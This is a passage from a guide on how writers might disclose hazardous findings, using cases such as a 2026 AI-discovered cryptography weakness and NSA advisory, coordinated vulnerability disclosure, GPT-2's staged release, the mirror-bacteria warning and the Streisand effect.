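| Delay until a fix | Defenders get time to repair a weakness | The fix never comes, or somebody else publishes first |
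| Staged release | The writer can watch what happens and stop | The harm is slow or invisible, and every stage attracts fresh attention |
| Full publication | Anyone can check the work and build on it | Nobody can undo it |

A writer can use several of these in turn, and it usually makes sense to start near the top.

### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government had to decide how to disclose a discovery about the encryption that protects the internet. They first gave private briefings, then issued a public warning that gave no details.

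While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use. They told the government but not the public. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios, VandeHei (2026) reported that the private talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

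Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company complied. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said that all three had. Both said Google's research had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) quotes the agency's statement of 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", which is too general to settle whether the NSA asked for a pause in cryptography research.

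By late November there were rumours online that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption, and that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used cipher. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on a newer kind of encryption. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin joked in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". It was unrelated to the secret weaknesses, but anyone following the news could easily confuse them.

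On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency identified neither the companies nor the algorithms. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

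Bitcoin and other digital currencies fell sharply over the next few days, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages left even experts struggling to judge the threat. The fall can't all be blamed on vagueness, since digital currencies depend on cryptography and some of the selling may have been sensible.

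On 3 December, the Financial Times linked the warning to the two companies' findings. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's cybersecurity agency told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, though he too saw no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies confirmed their role two days later.

The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, named no algorithm. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. An American official told Axios the same day that "bank accounts are not being drained".

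### What the vagueness protected

The methods, which were the most dangerous part, stayed secret throughout, but the identity of the affected algorithms was harder to hide. In its advisory, the NSA told operators which algorithms to look for in their systems and which older ones they could use as a stopgap. The same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), which compared these lists with the agency's earlier advice and concluded that one widely used family of algorithms was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

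Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the NSA had recommended the same stopgaps in earlier guidance, so he would have expected to see them with or without a new attack. He and Valsorda disagree about how surprising the lists were. Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent estimate that the family is weak, and thinks the NSA would certainly print these lists if it were. If there was also an 80 percent chance that the NSA would print them when nothing was wrong, the reader's estimate rises only to 56 percent. If that chance was 10 percent, the estimate rises to 91 percent. Valsorda also had other clues, including the agency's sudden acceptance of a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against.

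The NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues. Hurst is right that an organisation able to switch to the new methods now doesn't need to know which old one is weak. But one that can't switch for two years needs to know what to rely on until then, and any useful answer reveals something about the problem. Likewise, a warning to civilians to stay away from a certain kind of site reveals something about what the targeting system gets wrong.

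Secrecy probably also delayed other discoverers less than it would have a few years ago. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, using similar tools. They have not said whether these were the same weaknesses, but a third developer with a strong model might well find them too. This is a good reason to warn people early, even if the warning leaves out the details.

### What the vagueness cost

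Matthew Garrett, a security developer, observed that people had taken the NSA's statement to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends". He then had to work through the agency's wording in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) to find out what it recommended. Prince told people to assume the worst about RSA too, while Valsorda and Bellovin thought the advisory still treated it as acceptable for now. An administrator who believed Prince might have spent the first week replacing the wrong thing.

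Many readers were also outside the NSA's intended audience. Bellovin explained that the agency has to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so it worries about adversaries who record messages now to decrypt decades later. Few people need to protect personal data, such as their shopping history, for that long.

The missing details led to some suspicion. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculated that the NSA had known of the weakness for years and spoke up only because AI had made it impossible to hide. This has not been confirmed, but the agency has a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed, and outsiders have little evidence to test the theory against while the findings are secret.

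The more serious harm is to oversight. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was smart. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a first look at any significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. He may be right about a working attack on encryption, but a rule about who may do research is a public matter, and an enemy gains little from reading it.

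The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) drew a useful distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supported caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposed slowing discovery itself, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed beside the article. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument against slowing research in their joint statement. If the Reuters account is right, the two companies had already paused their own research, which the statement didn't mention.

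Much of the confusion came from poor coordination rather than from keeping the methods secret. The 5 December statement disclosed nothing technical, but readers learned from it who had made the discovery, that it was unrelated to Anthropic's published attack, and that both companies would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. If those facts had been published with the first warning, people would have had less to guess about. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies expected, which may explain why they weren't ready.

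A writer who withholds part of a story can prepare a statement in advance. It should give the main fact, who needs to act, and the general type of detail left out. The statement can also correct a harmful wrong guess, but answering every guess is unwise because each denial helps readers narrow down what was withheld.

### Redaction

In April 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would need. They had circulated the full version in the White House and released a redacted one to the public. They warned that American data centres were open to spying and sabotage, and that one type of attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for months, but they left out how the attack worked.

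That division follows the usual advice about methods, and the comparison of costs is what a legislator most needs. But a saboteur can also learn from it that a cheap and neglected attack exists, which makes it an attention hazard. Readers also couldn't check the figure, and the Harrises' firm works in the field that would benefit if the government took the warning seriously. The Harrises could reasonably reply that officials had the evidence. A writer without access to officials could ask a named independent expert to read the full version and say publicly whether it supports the short one.

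Readers can also recover redacted text. In 2005 the US military released a report on the shooting of an Italian intelligence officer at a checkpoint in Iraq, and readers recovered the blacked-out passages by copying the text into another document. A year earlier, the researchers David Naccache and Claire Whelan measured the width of a blacked-out word in a declassified White House memo about Osama bin Laden. They tested which dictionary words would fit both the gap and the sentence, and settled on "Egyptian". Rewriting a sentence to leave out a sensitive detail is safer than blacking it out, because a black bar shows where the detail was and how long it is.

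### Waiting for a fix

Computer security researchers have the most practice at delaying publication. They tell the software maker about a flaw first and the public after it is fixed, a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder also sets a deadline, because makers used to leave reports unanswered for months. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker issues a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

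There is fair evidence that publicity makes companies act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a fix appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no details of the flaw itself.

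The risk of waiting is that somebody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that outsiders rediscover about 6 percent of secretly held flaws in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated 15 to 20 percent for different software. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, the risk over 90 days is between 1 and 5 percent, which is small compared with the benefit of a fix. But both estimates date from before AI models could search for flaws.

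An embargo can also leak. In October 2026 security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Word got out early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP released the fixes on 21 October. Five days later there were successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no reports of mass exploitation. The case suggests that anyone planning an embargo should decide beforehand what to release if it leaks.

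The 90-day disclosure model works well for a weakness in a targeting system, because an army can repair it. It works less well for cryptography, because no single maker can fix an algorithm and replacing one across the internet takes years. The deadline would expire long before most people were safe. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods, and an open-ended delay leaves the decision with the people who have the most reason to extend it. They could have tied publication to an event, such as most internet traffic moving to the new standards.

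A writer can set officials a deadline, as security researchers do when they report a flaw to a software vendor, by telling them that the article will appear on a certain date unless they identify a specific danger. Unlike a software flaw, the existence of a programme can't be patched before that date.

If a delay has no end date, the public may have to make decisions without the information being withheld. In 2004, New York Times reporters learned that the NSA was eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants. The White House argued that publication would help terrorists, and the newspaper held the story for more than a year, during which Americans re-elected the president without knowing about the programme. The story ran in December 2005, when one of the reporters was about to include it in a book. A writer who agrees to a delay should therefore ask what the public will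 have to decide in the meantime.

### Staged release and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions.

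When OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, many researchers thought it was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The delay could also only work until someone else trained a similar model. In August, two recent computer science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of that size for $672. Staged release gave OpenAI a few months, in which it found no strong evidence of misuse. That was useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

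Publishing in stages works only if the publisher can learn something between them. OpenAI could look for machine-written spam between releases. A writer who reveals that a secret programme exists, and plans to reveal its size a month later, probably won't learn in that month how a rival's defence ministry has reacted. Each instalment also gets its own headlines, so five short articles may attract more attention than one long one. It is often more useful to show the work to different readers in turn. A writer who briefs officials first can see whether they act, and a specialist who reads the next draft can catch mistakes before the public sees them.

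### Mirror life and the case for a public warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and released a 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* to support the warning. Many biological molecules come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and natural organisms use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

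They could have briefed a few governments instead. They went public partly because they thought that making such an organism would take at least a decade and a large, skilled effort, so a malicious reader couldn't do much with the warning. The people most likely to make one were well-meaning researchers who hadn't seen the danger, and some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells. Only a public argument could reach all of those researchers, their funders and the students who might join the field. Publishing the full reasoning also let other biologists look for mistakes in it. Some thought the warning premature, but meetings to discuss limits on the research began in Paris in 2025.

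The warning still drew attention to a possible catastrophe that few people had considered, and nobody yet knows whether that will matter in twenty years. But staying silent would also have been dangerous, because the research would have continued.

The weaknesses in cryptography were different in almost every respect. A capable attacker could use the method soon after reading it, and most people could protect themselves by updating their software, without understanding the mathematics. A report on a secret AGI project could resemble either case. If the danger is that scientists are building something they can't control, a detailed public argument may be the only way to persuade enough of them to stop. A report describing a training technique that a rival could use next month is closer to the cryptography case.

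### Where to publish

A newspaper has lawyers, experienced editors and an established way of asking officials for comment, but the writer loses control of the headline and often of the date. Specialists on a forum correct mistakes quickly, though the first version may already have spread. On a personal site, the writer controls the wording and can update it at any time, but has no publisher to pay for a lawyer. Peer review suits a technical argument like the one about mirror life, but it is slow, and each reviewer is another person who might leak the paper.

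A writer can divide a story between outlets, for example by reporting in a newspaper that a programme exists and explaining how they know in a longer account on a research institute's site.

### Why deletion can backfire

Publishing first and deleting the post if it causes trouble is a poor plan, because trying to hide information can spread it further. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand. In 2003 she sued for $50 million over an aerial photograph of her house, one of thousands in a survey of the Californian coast. The photograph had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, including twice by her own lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site over the following month.

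France's domestic intelligence agency also drew attention to a military site by trying to suppress an article about it. In 2013 the agency wanted French Wikipedia to delete its article on a radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute, but would not say which part was secret. It then summoned a volunteer and pressed him into deleting the article. Another volunteer, in Switzerland, restored it, and people viewed it more than 120,000 times in one weekend, making it the most-read page on French Wikipedia.

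Famous cases are a biased sample, because nobody hears about the deletions that worked. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) offer better evidence in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, a study of China's block on the photo-sharing app Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. The block reduced Instagram use, but millions of people also acquired virtual private networks, tools for getting around censorship. One such app rose from outside the thousand most popular downloads to sixth place. The new users then joined other blocked sites such as Twitter and Facebook and began reading forbidden political pages, although many had shown no interest in politics before.

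The block backfired because it suddenly took away something people were used to having. People seem less drawn to information they have never had. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used them, and access alone led almost none to read foreign news. Quietly withholding information from the start therefore seems much less likely to arouse interest than removing it later, especially when few people know there is anything to look for.

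This evidence concerns ordinary internet users, who can lose interest after a week, but an intelligence service that collects copies of deleted posts probably won't. Deleting a post may still be right if it endangers a named person, since casual readers will find it harder to come across, but deletion is not a reliable way to keep a method from a government.

### After publication

A writer remains responsible for a report after publishing it. Correcting the original doesn't help people who read a copy, so the writer should also send the correction to the journalists, officials and other writers who relied on the mistake. The writer should keep a dated list of changes so that readers can see what the report used to claim.

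If a writer removes a hazardous detail from a published report, a public note explaining the danger would send people to archived copies. A note reading "edited on 4 May" is true and gives readers little reason to search. The writer can then privately ask sites that hold copies to remove the passage. If the detail exposed a person, the writer should tell that person before anyone else.

People can also use accurate reports to support claims the writers never made. Someone may cite an article about a Chinese data centre as proof that China is about to build AGI, or as a reason to bomb the site. The writer can't answer every such post, but should answer one that reaches a legislator or a large newspaper. The writer need only publish one short reply explaining what the evidence supports, and can then link to it each time. The reply should begin with the correct claim, because a headline that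 repeats the false one will spread it. The writer might also offer to speak to the legislator's staff, who are usually easier to persuade before the legislator has made a speech on the subject.

If someone else leaks the story while the writer is still holding it back, the writer should first establish exactly what has come out, because a leaked fact doesn't make the rest of the file public. The writer should also consider whether a comment would confirm a rumour that a rival still doubts. After the Financial Times story, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs but still named no algorithm. Anyone the leak puts at risk needs an immediate warning, and defenders who were waiting for an agreed date need whatever advice is ready. If errors in the leaked version could do harm, the writer has a good reason to publish the prepared text early, still without the details that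 the advisers voted to leave out.

Writers should also decide whether and when to publish material they have withheld. The reason for withholding it may disappear when an army repairs a weakness, a source is safely out of the country or a programme closes. If an army retires a targeting system, a full account of how it failed may help the next buyer more than it helps an enemy, and the writer should then publish the withheld details.
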